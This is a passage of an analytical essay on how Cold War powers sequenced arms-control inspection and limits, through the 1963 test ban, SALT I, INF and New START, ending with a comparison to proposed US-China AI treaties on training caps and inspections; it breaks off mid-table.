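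Secrecy also protected the missiles. The launch sites were "soft", meaning they could not withstand a nearby nuclear explosion, and woods hid them from observers on the ground. There were so few sites that an attacker who knew their locations could hope to destroy nearly all of them before they fired. Khrushchev told McCloy that letting inspectors roam the country to check a test ban would give the American general staff what it had long wanted.

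Most of the Soviet ability to strike the United States lay in bombers and submarines, and another 250 to 300 launchers could hit targets in Europe and elsewhere around the Soviet border, so an American attack on the intercontinental sites would still have invited terrible retaliation. But a government with 25 intercontinental launchers would not want to rely on the threat of retaliation, and inspection would have made its position worse.

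By late 1961 American satellites had already found part of what inspectors would have seen. Inspection could therefore do less harm to the Soviet Union, though Soviet leaders may not have known how much less. The analysts admitted that the photographs left significant gaps, and they could only infer that each launcher had spare missiles.

### What Washington feared and what it had to hide

Finkelstein thought that Soviet military strength depended far more on secrecy than Western strength did. Much of what a Soviet inspector might learn about the location of American forces was already public, so Washington would give up less by offering that kind of access.

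Washington's greater fear was of Soviet weapons it could not see. In 1960 the CIA's forecast of Soviet missiles for the following year was at least six times too high. Soviet secrecy had hidden weakness so well that it encouraged the Americans to arm against missiles that did not exist. According to Gresham, General Power of the Strategic Air Command wanted some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the United States eventually built. Accurate inspection might have spared Moscow some of that competition, but it would first have revealed how far behind the Soviets were.

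The United States also had secrets to protect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) trace American thinking about them back to a 1951 CIA estimate, which found that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but carry a greater risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". According to their online appendix, the CIA expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, where the United States was ahead, and the United States to gain more general information, because Soviet society was so closed. The CIA recommended keeping technical specifications out of the inspections, even though the Americans would then learn less too.

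American officials had similar worries about a freeze on missile numbers in 1964. They feared that inspectors checking the freeze would learn about the design of American warheads, and decided that such factory inspections were not in the country's interest. An inspecting country can also give away its own secrets by challenging what it is told. At the July 1963 meeting recorded by the U.S. State Department, McCone said that Soviet declarations were certain to differ from American estimates. To resolve the differences, the United States would have to reveal something about how it gathered intelligence.

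Inspection had smaller drawbacks for Washington than for Moscow, but it still had some. Coe and Vaynman think American officials seldom had to examine these drawbacks closely, because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse inspection. The officials' confidence in the benefits of openness was therefore partly untested.

### Being ahead and being open

The United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and more open, while the Soviet Union was behind and more closed. The missile talks alone are not enough to separate these two differences, but some other cases help.

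| State and forces | Military position | Society | Attitude to inspection of what it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, nuclear forces, around 1960 | Ahead | Open | Demanded it |
| Soviet Union, long-range missiles, around 1960 | Behind | Closed | Resisted it |
| Soviet Union, conventional forces, around 1960 | Ahead | Closed | Resisted it |
| Britain, armed forces, early 1930s | Short of supplies | Open | Resisted it |

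Coe and Vaynman describe the British case. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised under the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against a German attack. Ministers feared that inspectors would expose how little the promise was worth, so Britain resisted inspection even though it had a free press and a parliament.

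Zorin's objection to "control over armaments" covered troops as well as missiles, even though the Soviet Union had more divisions than the West, so hiding weakness was probably not Moscow's only motive. Finkelstein's explanation is that secrecy was essential to the way Communist governments ruled. Inspectors with wide access would have threatened that system whatever they found at the army bases.

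The test is imperfect because inspectors travelling around to count divisions might also have found missile sites. The Soviet lead may also have been smaller than it looked. At the 1963 meeting Adrian Fisher, the deputy director of the American disarmament agency, reported that officials had come to think so, although McNamara and General Taylor disagreed. Still, the British and Soviet cases together suggest that weakness and a closed society can each make a government resist inspection.

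Being ahead also affects which limits a government wants. McNamara opposed a cut of 50 to 75 per cent in strategic weapons because the West would give up nuclear superiority without a comparable cut in Soviet conventional forces. He also said he automatically doubted the proposal because it began with the weapons Moscow wanted to cut first. Better inspection would not have removed that doubt, though it would have answered some of his other objections.

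The side that is ahead may also have more technical secrets to lose, as the United States did in 1947, when it would not set a date for inspections of its atomic plants.

### Enough inspection for one side, too much for the other

Coe and Vaynman turn this problem into a general theory of why arms control is rare. They consider two states, one of which might build weapons secretly while the other tries to detect it. An agreement satisfies both only if inspections are likely enough to catch violations to deter them, but don't reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or building up its own forces.

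The first requirement can be written as an inequality. Leaving out a factor that discounts later gains, a state will not cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war, G is how much better off a newly armed state would be than one caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the chance that cheating ends the agreement, multiplied by the most a state could lose if it ended. Cheating can end the agreement either by succeeding and becoming obvious or by being found by inspectors. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost.

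The first requirement sets a minimum for τ, and this minimum rises if a state can arm quickly or if new weapons would make a large difference. The second requirement sets a maximum. Suppose one government needs a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation, but any inspection that gives it more than a 40 per cent chance would also show it how to attack successfully. No level of inspection would then suit both governments, and they could agree only if satellites, spies and other means that need no permission were good enough on their own.

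If inspection revealed nothing useful for war, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could increase inspection until cheating was no longer worthwhile. On this theory, the obstacle to arms control is that a state cannot reliably promise not to exploit what its inspectors learn, rather than distrust by itself.

Soviet leaders had some reason to expect the United States to exploit their concessions. At the 1963 meeting, Rusk asked what the United States should do if Moscow withdrew ten divisions from East Germany. McNamara suggested taking advantage of the withdrawal by building up NATO's forces. Rusk doubted that the allies would agree. McNamara was talking about a reduction rather than an inspection report, but a Soviet official who heard him would hardly have felt safer about sharing target information.

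Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three groups of cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could count during construction, but not armies or aircraft, which would have needed inspectors. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service, although it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. These sites also held information that could have helped the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The case suggests that a government may refuse inspection for reasons other than planning to cheat.

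According to a 1963 American disarmament agency paper, Moscow's main concern about inspection was that access to its territory might reveal more targets and improve the chances of a first strike. Its second concern was having a foreign authority on Soviet soil that it could not control. Moscow accepted inspection of Antarctica in 1959, where it had no such secrets to protect, so it did not oppose all foreign inspection on principle.

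For the 1950s and 1960s, this evidence is good on American fears but thinner on Soviet ones. Coe and Vaynman say that internal Soviet discussions are "not readily available". For those years they rely mainly on public statements and on what American officials believed, though they draw on Soviet memoirs and Politburo accounts for the 1980s. The record of Khrushchev's talks with McCloy helps because Khrushchev was speaking in private, though still to an opponent.

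Coe and Vaynman's account of the 1964 freeze is also incomplete. They argue that the freeze failed and a similar agreement succeeded in 1972 because the United States put spy satellites into orbit in between. But American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1960. Better coverage may well have made the difference, but the growth of the Soviet force may have too. As they note, a freeze in 1964 would have left Moscow well behind, so it had a reason to refuse even if the freeze had required no inspections.

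The three arms races they study account for about 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but the figure does not measure how much of the spending better inspection arrangements could have prevented, since other causes were also at work. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book argues that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can also make agreement possible.

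The theory explains why two states might find no amount of inspection acceptable to both. It also doesn't address the order of steps, which Washington and Moscow disputed. A state that opens itself to inspection first takes on the security risk immediately and has to hope that the limits will follow.

### A small model of the order

A simple model, invented here for illustration, adds that delay. A state will accept inspection first if

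qB > E,

where q is the chance that the limits follow, B is the benefit of having them, and E is the state's exposure. It will accept limits first if

(1 − p)B > pL,

where p is the chance that the other side cheats without being caught, and L is the loss if it does.

Suppose that B is 10, E is 6 and L is 40. The state will accept inspection first only if it thinks the chance of limits following is above 0.6, and limits first only if it thinks the chance of undetected cheating is below 0.2. A state that puts the first chance below 0.6 and the second above 0.2 will refuse both orders, even though it would benefit from an agreement that everyone kept.

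Two governments can also reach opposite conclusions while valuing the agreement equally. In the next table, B stays at 10 and L at 40 for both, and each government sees an even chance that limits will follow inspection. Washington has less to fear from exposure than Moscow does, while Moscow has less to fear from secret cheating by the other side, because the American press or Congress might reveal it.

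| | Washington | Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, E | 2 | 6 |
| Chance of undetected cheating by the other side, p | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Expected result of inspection first, qB − E | +3 | −1 |
| Expected result of limits first, (1 − p)B − pL | −5 | +7.5 |

Each side accepts only its own order, but neither has to be acting in bad faith. Moscow would change its position only if the limits were more certain or the inspection less revealing, and Washington only if cheating were easier to detect.

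Dividing the programme into small steps helps because a state can stop if the other side fails to deliver. Suppose ten equal steps each bring a benefit of 1 and an exposure of 0.6. The ratio of exposure to benefit is the same as before, so a state that judged each step separately would still want a chance above 0.6 that the other side will deliver. But suppose also that the other side is either sincere and will always deliver, or insincere and never will. With a sincere partner, the state gains 4 over the whole programme. With an insincere one, it loses 0.6 at the first step and then withdraws. If q is the chance that the partner is sincere, the state should begin if 4q is greater than 0.6(1 − q), which is true whenever q is above about 0.13.

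This is a large improvement on 0.6, but it assumes that bad faith is apparent immediately. An insincere government might honour the early steps and stop once it had learned enough.

Small steps give less protection to a state worried about secret cheating, because it does not know when to stop. It could complete all ten cuts, believing that the other side had done the same, and suffer the full loss of 40. Inspection therefore has to increase as the cuts deepen. The early cuts are less dangerous, since both sides still have most of their weapons. If undetected cheating on the first cut caused a loss of only 1 instead of 4, a state could accept that cut as long as the chance of cheating was below 0.5. Wiesner's willingness to relax inspection for a 30 per cent cut rested on similar reasoning.

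The harm from exposure can outlast the benefits of arms limits, but the model treats them as equally lasting. Suppose the agreement collapses after five of the ten steps, when the state has gained 5 from the limits and lost 3 through exposure. Both sides can then rebuild their forces, so the gain may disappear, but each side will still know what its inspectors saw.

Some secrets go out of date. A September 1961 count of Soviet launchers would have been of little use two years later. The location of a fixed site stays useful for longer, and the analysts assumed that even a faster Soviet programme would need about 18 months to bring a new site into operation. Secrets also do not always divide into ten equal parts, since the first visit to a country with five missile complexes may reveal a fifth of its force.

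The model leaves out what a state learns by inspecting the other side. This omission matters for Open Skies, which promised no arms limits, so q is zero. A government would propose such a scheme only if it expected to learn more than it gave away or valued reassurance against surprise attack for its own sake, and both were probably true of Eisenhower.

### Were the plans propaganda?

The model assumes that both governments cared about the result. They may instead have written their plans for the public and chosen terms that the other side was bound to reject.

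There is good evidence that concern for appearances shaped some American positions. According to the instructions for the September 1961 talks, printed with the telegram from McCloy and Dean, willingness to resume would "help maintain our posture of reasonableness". Coe and Vaynman report that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse. In 1963 McNamara complained to his colleagues that they were spending too much time on proposals "that might be of propaganda value" and too little on smaller measures that might work.

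Finkelstein saw the same habit in Moscow. Inspection is technical and hard to explain in a newspaper column, while "ban the bomb" fits easily. A Soviet diplomat could support strict control in general and leave Western delegates to explain to an uninterested public why the details were inadequate. Bloomfield and colleagues warned that such speeches were only the "manifest" part of Soviet policy, and that anyone who relied on them would misjudge the whole.

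Both sides made similar arguments in private, which suggests that they were not concerned only with appearances. Khrushchev complained to McCloy that inspectors would be spies, and the CIA weighed the risks of inspection in a secret paper. In July 1963 the most senior American officials spent a meeting on the merits of cuts of 50 and 75 per cent, and Foster told them that the Gromyko umbrella might be a serious concession. Kaysen wondered what the United States would have to concede, at a minimum, to get a serious agreement, and whether it was ready to do so.

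Both governments also changed their terms, sometimes making real sacrifices. Moscow accepted Western troop ceilings in 1955 and later offered to admit inspectors to the launch pads of the missiles it kept. Washington offered in 1957 to stop nuclear tests before the detection system was ready, and in 1962 gave up much of its freedom to modernise its missiles. Concessions can be propaganda too, especially if a government expects the other side to refuse them. Washington's retreat in 1955, when Moscow accepted much of the Western plan, is the clearest sign that a government had proposed more than it wanted.

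The wish to look reasonable probably explains why both governments kept producing such ambitious plans, but it explains less well why each preferred a particular order. Military interests explain most of the terms they refused to change. If Moscow had wanted only good publicity, it could have promised full inspection from the first day and let the talks fail over foreign bases. Instead it kept resisting inspection of the weapons each side retained, although this gave Western speakers one of their best arguments. Washington likewise accepted the embarrassment of having no overall deadline for disarmament.

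### How well the labels fit

The labels "verification-first" and "limits-first" fit the dispute best in 1946 and 1947, when each government wanted the other to act first. From 1948 on, they are a poor guide to when either side would allow inspection to start, and both 1962 drafts began inspection and reductions together.

They remain fairly accurate about retained weapons. Washington wanted inspectors to check those weapons during the reductions, and Moscow did not, apart from its offer on launch pads.

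The labels "inspection first" and "reductions first" make the two positions sound more principled than they were. Moscow asked for early inspection when the atomic plants were American, and Washington hesitated when inspectors might see its warhead designs. Both governments also followed their interests in choosing which weapons to cut first, a question neither label covers. Moscow wanted early cuts in long-range nuclear forces, where it was behind, and McNamara would not give up the American lead in them while the Soviet army kept its own lead.

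## How later treaties got past the quarrel

The two powers never settled how much inspection should come before general disarmament. After 1962 they gradually turned to smaller agreements, where the question was easier to answer or did not come up.

### The test ban of 1963

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* (Scoville, 1959) described the results for a CIA journal. The scientists recommended 160 to 170 listening posts on land and about ten ships. They thought this network would probably identify any explosion of at least one kiloton, equal to a thousand tons of TNT, unless it was underground.

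A nuclear explosion in the open air is hard to hide. It sends out pressure waves and a radio pulse, and the wind carries radioactive debris across borders, where aircraft can collect it within days. The debris from a deep underground explosion stays below the surface. Other countries record only a tremor, which the government responsible can call an earthquake. To find out which it was, somebody has to search the site for recent tunnels or drill for radioactive material. The scientists expected perhaps 100 requests a year for such visits, even if nobody asked about tremors weaker than those from a five-kiloton explosion.

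By late 1962 the main dispute was over how many of these visits the Soviet Union would allow each year. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) gives the earlier figures. The later ones come from his joint letter with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), and from a newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

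| Date | Inspections a year the West wanted | Inspections a year Moscow offered |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 1962 | 12 to 20 | 2 or 3 at one point |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| April 1963, according to the press | 30 spread over seven years | 2 or 3, with a hint that Khrushchev might withdraw them |
| July 1963 | None, if the ban left out underground tests | None |

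As a rough illustration, if there were 100 suspicious tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose at random which to visit, they would visit at least one secret test 68 per cent of the time with 20 inspections, 31 per cent with seven and 14 per cent with three. The real odds were probably higher, because better seismology had reduced the number of unexplained tremors by 1963 and inspectors would not have chosen at random, but a visit to a test site might have found nothing. On these figures, the West had already given up more certainty by coming down from 20 inspections to seven than it would have lost by accepting three.

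Khrushchev also had reason to feel cheated, since he believed Arthur Dean had told a Soviet deputy minister that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev replied to Kennedy in January that he considered inspection unnecessary and had offered two or three visits only to reach an agreement.

They also disagreed about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections and thought the rest would then be easy. Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to agree first on how the inspectors would work, and in their letter they called the disagreement an impasse. It was much the same argument as Tsarapkin's about the bearskin.

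Khrushchev got around the quarrel by leaving underground tests out of the proposed ban. In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July 1963, quoted in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, he offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. On 15 July he told the American and British negotiators, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, that he would allow no inspection at all. According to the State Department, they saw no use in arguing and accepted the limited ban as a first step towards a complete one. Harriman said in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that the limited ban would relieve public fears about the effects of atmospheric tests on future generations. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

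The limits therefore came first, and the treaty provided for no inspection afterwards. The United States could accept this because it could detect most violations from outside the Soviet Union, without Soviet permission.

McCloy had suggested something similar in July 1961, when Khrushchev insisted on linking a test ban to general disarmament. Two years later Khrushchev had dropped that demand. He had written to Kennedy that the end of the Cuban crisis made a test ban easier to settle, and his weapon designers had completed the large series of tests they had been pressing for. France was still testing and refused to sign, but Khrushchev no longer treated that as an obstacle.

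The treaty did not slow testing much. Both powers moved their tests underground and conducted more tests after 1963 than before. Governments did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996. The ban would allow on-site inspections, but Baker noted in 2023 that it was not on track to enter into force.

### Counting launchers from space in 1972

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the two agreements known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each side defend two areas against incoming missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. In 1974 the two countries reduced this to one area each. The second agreement, which was meant to last five years, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines.

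The negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles because a satellite can photograph a silo but not a spare missile in a shed. Silos, missile submarines and the large radars needed for missile defence also take a long time to build, so neither side could add many before the other noticed.

Each government would use its own satellites and other remote sensors, which the agreements called national technical means, to check the other's compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately conceal things from them. Neither had to change its existing building practices, so a shipyard that already assembled submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

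This removed most of the exposure problem, because the Soviet Union revealed little that the Americans did not already know. American satellites would have kept photographing Soviet missile sites even without an agreement. No foreigner had to enter a Soviet base or factory, and a photograph taken from space does not show how a warhead works.

Knowing where Soviet missiles were had also become less useful to an attacker. In 1961 the Soviet Union had only a few unprotected launchers. By 1972 it had about 1,600 on land, mostly in hardened silos, as well as many missiles in submarines. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land, though it was ahead in warheads and bombers. Khrushchev had feared that a count would reveal Soviet weakness, but by 1972 a count of launchers made the Soviet Union look strong.

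Verification came before limits in 1972, because satellites had been operating for more than a decade when the limits took effect. The United States got the order it had always wanted, and the Soviet Union did not have to admit inspectors. Better satellites and rough nuclear parity both helped make this possible, but they developed over the same years, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Soviet attitudes had also changed. In 1962 Soviet diplomats had objected to spy satellites at the UN, and in 1964 Tsarapkin had defended anti-missile missiles as purely defensive.

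Relying on satellites also restricted what the agreements could cover, because a satellite cannot count the warheads inside a missile. The 1972 agreements did not limit warhead numbers, and both sides went on to fit many of their missiles with several warheads each. The number of launchers stayed roughly level, but they could hit considerably more targets.

### The INF Treaty of 1987

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These included the Soviet SS-20, which threatened Western Europe, and the American Pershing II, which could reach the Soviet Union from West Germany. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* describes such missiles as destabilising because they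 would take less than ten minutes to reach their targets.

The treaty put declarations, inspection and destruction on one timetable.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 December 1987 | The two sides sign, and exchange lists of their missiles, launchers and sites as of 1 November |
| 1 June 1988 | The treaty takes effect; each side has 30 days to update its lists |
| July and August 1988 | Baseline inspections: each side visits the other's declared sites and checks the numbers |
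| Within 18 months of taking effect | Both destroy all missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres |
| Within three years | Both destroy all the longer-range ones |
| Until 2001 | Short-notice inspections continue, at 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years and 10 for the last five |

By the final deadline the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors watching. Each side could also station inspectors continuously outside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The Americans chose Votkinsk, in Russia, because the plant there made a permitted long-range missile that resembled the banned SS-20.

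Inspection came before nearly all the reductions, as Washington had always wanted. But both governments had already ratified a treaty with fixed dates for destroying the missiles, so Moscow did not have to open its bases in the hope that limits would follow. The baseline inspectors counted weapons that the Soviet Union still had, a practice Zorin had called control over armaments in 1961. Those weapons would all be gone within three years, so inspection exposed much less of lasting value.

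The treaty also avoided the old argument about who decides when a stage is complete. It had no control council to vote on whether to continue. The deadlines applied automatically, and a government that lost confidence in the other could withdraw with six months' notice.

A complete ban also simplified the inspectors' work, as it would have under the plan Khrushchev described to McCloy. The treaty let each side remove and keep its warheads, so nobody had to inspect them.

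The Soviet government had changed a great deal since 1962. Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to reduce the military burden on a weak economy and was relaxing censorship at home. Finkelstein had thought Communist governments needed secrecy to rule, and Gorbachev was the first Soviet leader to act as if his did not. In September 1986 his government agreed at a European security conference in Stockholm to let foreign inspectors check military exercises on Soviet soil. In February 1987 he stopped making a treaty on these missiles conditional on limits to American missile defence. He also had a military reason to sign, because the treaty would eliminate the Pershing II missiles.

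In 1987 the United States asked for the right to inspect almost any suspicious site. When Moscow indicated that it might agree, American officials began to think about having Soviet inspectors in their own weapons factories and intelligence facilities, and in August they withdrew the demand. The final treaty confined inspectors to agreed sites and left the search for hidden missiles largely to national technical means. This reversal strongly supports the suspicion that Washington had sometimes proposed more openness than it wanted.

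Baker counts the INF system among the strongest in nuclear arms control and finds that these systems had no known major failures. He also notes that the two powers accepted inspections of the missiles it covered before they accepted inspections of long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. They agreed to inspections of long-range missiles in 1991, in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I).

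### Why the treaties do not vindicate the 1962 plans

The later treaties left both countries with enormous arsenals, so they don't show that the drafts of 1962 would have worked if the negotiators had been more flexible. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the peaks at more than 30,000 American warheads and more than 40,000 Soviet ones, and the two countries together still had tens of thousands when the INF inspectors finished their first visits.

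Large arsenals make inspection easier, because a small violation changes little. If the Soviet Union had hidden 50 SS-20s in 1991, the United States could still have destroyed it many times over. If each side had kept only ten missiles under a Gromyko umbrella, 50 hidden missiles would have been five times the legal force. The treaties of 1963, 1972 and 1987 never tested whether inspection could make such small arsenals safe, and nobody has solved the problem of hidden warheads, which Moscow described in 1955.

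The American stockpile has since fallen to about 3,700 warheads and the Russian one to about 4,300. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives arms control much of the credit for this, but some of the reductions had little to do with inspection. In 1991, as the Cold War was ending, the American and Soviet presidents both wanted to get rid of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and they announced that they would withdraw them without a treaty or inspectors.

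The later treaties show that Moscow's objection to inspecting retained weapons was not permanent. It faded when the Soviet Union had less weakness to hide and a leader less attached to secrecy. Neither condition existed in 1962, so a cleverer draft would probably not have overcome the objection.

### New START and its expiry

The last treaty in this line, New START, took effect on 5 February 2011. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists its limits for each side: 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. The two sides exchanged lists of their weapons, and each could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. The treaty guaranteed both inspections and reductions, but it gave the two sides seven years to get down to the limits, so inspections began well before the limits became binding.

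Ten of the 18 inspections were at bases with deployed weapons. Inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, which the host country could cover to hide their design. Each missile carried a unique identifier, much like the serial numbers that Bloomfield and Henkin had suggested decades earlier. Inspectors now routinely checked what each side kept, a kind of inspection the two governments had failed to agree on in the McCloy–Zorin talks.

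Russia suspended New START in February 2023. In a statement on the treaty's expiry, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia (2026) attributed the suspension partly to the unsatisfactory way the parties were implementing it. The American government continued to monitor Russian forces by other means. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the government concluded "with high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024. Satellites can support a judgement like that, but they are much less useful for counting the warheads on each missile.

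New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. President Donald Trump wanted a new treaty instead, and American officials complained that the old one left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal.

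The American defence-policy institute NIPP (2026) argued that Russia had already stopped implementing the treaty, so extending it would have bound only the United States. This argument is fair for inspections, which Russia had ended, but weaker for the limits, which the US government believed Russia was still broadly observing.

No treaty now limits American or Russian strategic weapons, and neither country has a treaty right to inspect the other's missile bases. The ABM Treaty ended when the United States withdrew in 2002, and the INF Treaty ended when it withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. The Limited Test Ban, which never depended on inspectors, is still in force.

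Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called the promise "useful but woefully insufficient" and proposed that the five main nuclear powers first freeze the size of their forces.

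China has more than 600 warheads, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), far fewer than the United States or Russia, and it has long held that those two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Its disarmament ambassador repeated this position in February. Xi's statement before the summit left it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The omission could be a small opening, or the statement may simply have been short.

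The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said it might become a starting point, but he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or with both Washington and China (РИА Новости, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026).

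## How proposed AI agreements order transparency and limits

Governments have agreed on little about AI that resembles arms control. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The more ambitious plans come from researchers and combine AI transparency (disclosure or inspection of AI chips, data centres, training runs, models or incidents) with AI limits (binding restrictions on building or using AI systems).

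### A staged path to a cap on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it is safe to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four of its researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

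The draft measures training in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that chips perform. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to move into a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable in general, but people could keep using existing models.

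No government is ready to sign this, so the researchers sketch a path towards it.

| Stage | What the two countries disclose | What they limit |
|---|---|---|
| One | Limited declarations about chips and AI research | Some uses of AI, such as being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| Two | Confidential yearly reports on important systems, including their capabilities, their hardware and the location and capacity of data centres; advance notice of large training runs | Nothing binding on training |
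| Three | Tests of ways to check what chips are doing | Negotiations on the cap and the research ban |
| Four | Full monitoring | The cap and the research ban take effect |

In two later stages, the world would solve the safety problems and then build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call the path hypothetical rather than a recommendation, and set no test for when to move to the next stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also starts with softer measures and leaves trial inspections of data centres until its fifth phase.

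This order puts verification first and moves more slowly than the one Washington proposed in 1962. The stage-two reports would list data centres but leave out algorithms and weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they would give a rival little to copy. As a last resort, though, the finished treaty would let governments sabotage or bomb the chips of a country that was building superintelligence. A government might reasonably fear that its list would show others where to attack, as Khrushchev feared inspectors would reveal his launch sites. The largest data centres are already visible from space, so the list would matter most for smaller or military ones.

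The cap would bind everyone as soon as the treaty took effect, but owners of small clusters would have up to two years to register them.

| H100s in the cluster | Time needed to reach the cap | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | None |

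For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the deadline for having monitoring ready falls at about when the cluster could first break the cap. The deadline therefore depends on how quickly somebody could cheat, which seems a better rule than either side proposed in 1955. But this rule assumes that each cluster works alone, and clusters can work together.

### Limits from the first day

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, would start with a cap on training and decide later what would justify raising it. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. Finke borrows this structure from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer but reverses the order. The convention's signatories agreed to do research first and did not have to cut emissions, and Finke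 thinks AI is moving too fast for that approach. A party could withdraw with four months' notice, roughly the time it took to complete the fastest frontier data centre built so far.

The parties would accept the cap before knowing what would lift it. Finke does not say when inspectors should arrive and leaves verification methods to other work. Finke also assumes that countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations, but a government worried about secret training would want stronger assurance.

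In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose a slowdown that would not wait for new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine hardware, and read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, much of which the companies already keep. This access would let them check finer limits than a cap on FLOP, such as a ban on autonomous AI research by AI systems. More refined tools could come later.

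Under this plan, limits and inspection begin together, with inspection at its widest from the start. The Soviet draft of 1962 would have delayed such wide access until the end of disarmament. Choussat and Khoja answer that AI companies' secrets are already easy to steal, because staff move between companies and foreign governments can bribe them or break into the networks. That is partly right, but a thief usually gets fragments, while the inspectors could read the whole archive. Choussat and Khoja also cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. But New START let the host cover the warheads, and inspectors inside an AI company would learn how the models work.

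The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a much cruder cap, on the gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. Satellites can detect such large sites, and the plan adds declarations, chip accounting and inspections. It would probably expose the least of any of these proposals, since the limit applies to buildings. Like the SALT I freeze on launchers, it would allow improvement within the limit, since a company could keep training better models in its existing data centres.

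None of these proposals deliberately puts off inspection until the limits have been carried out, as Gromyko's did in 1946.

### What each kind of check reveals

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of American, Chinese and European authors, deals with verification rather than a particular limit. It examines how governments could turn their goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The paper is meant to help both countries prepare for more capable AI, and a treaty could use this groundwork whether it put transparency or limits first.

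The methods differ widely in how much they give away.

| Check | What the other side learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
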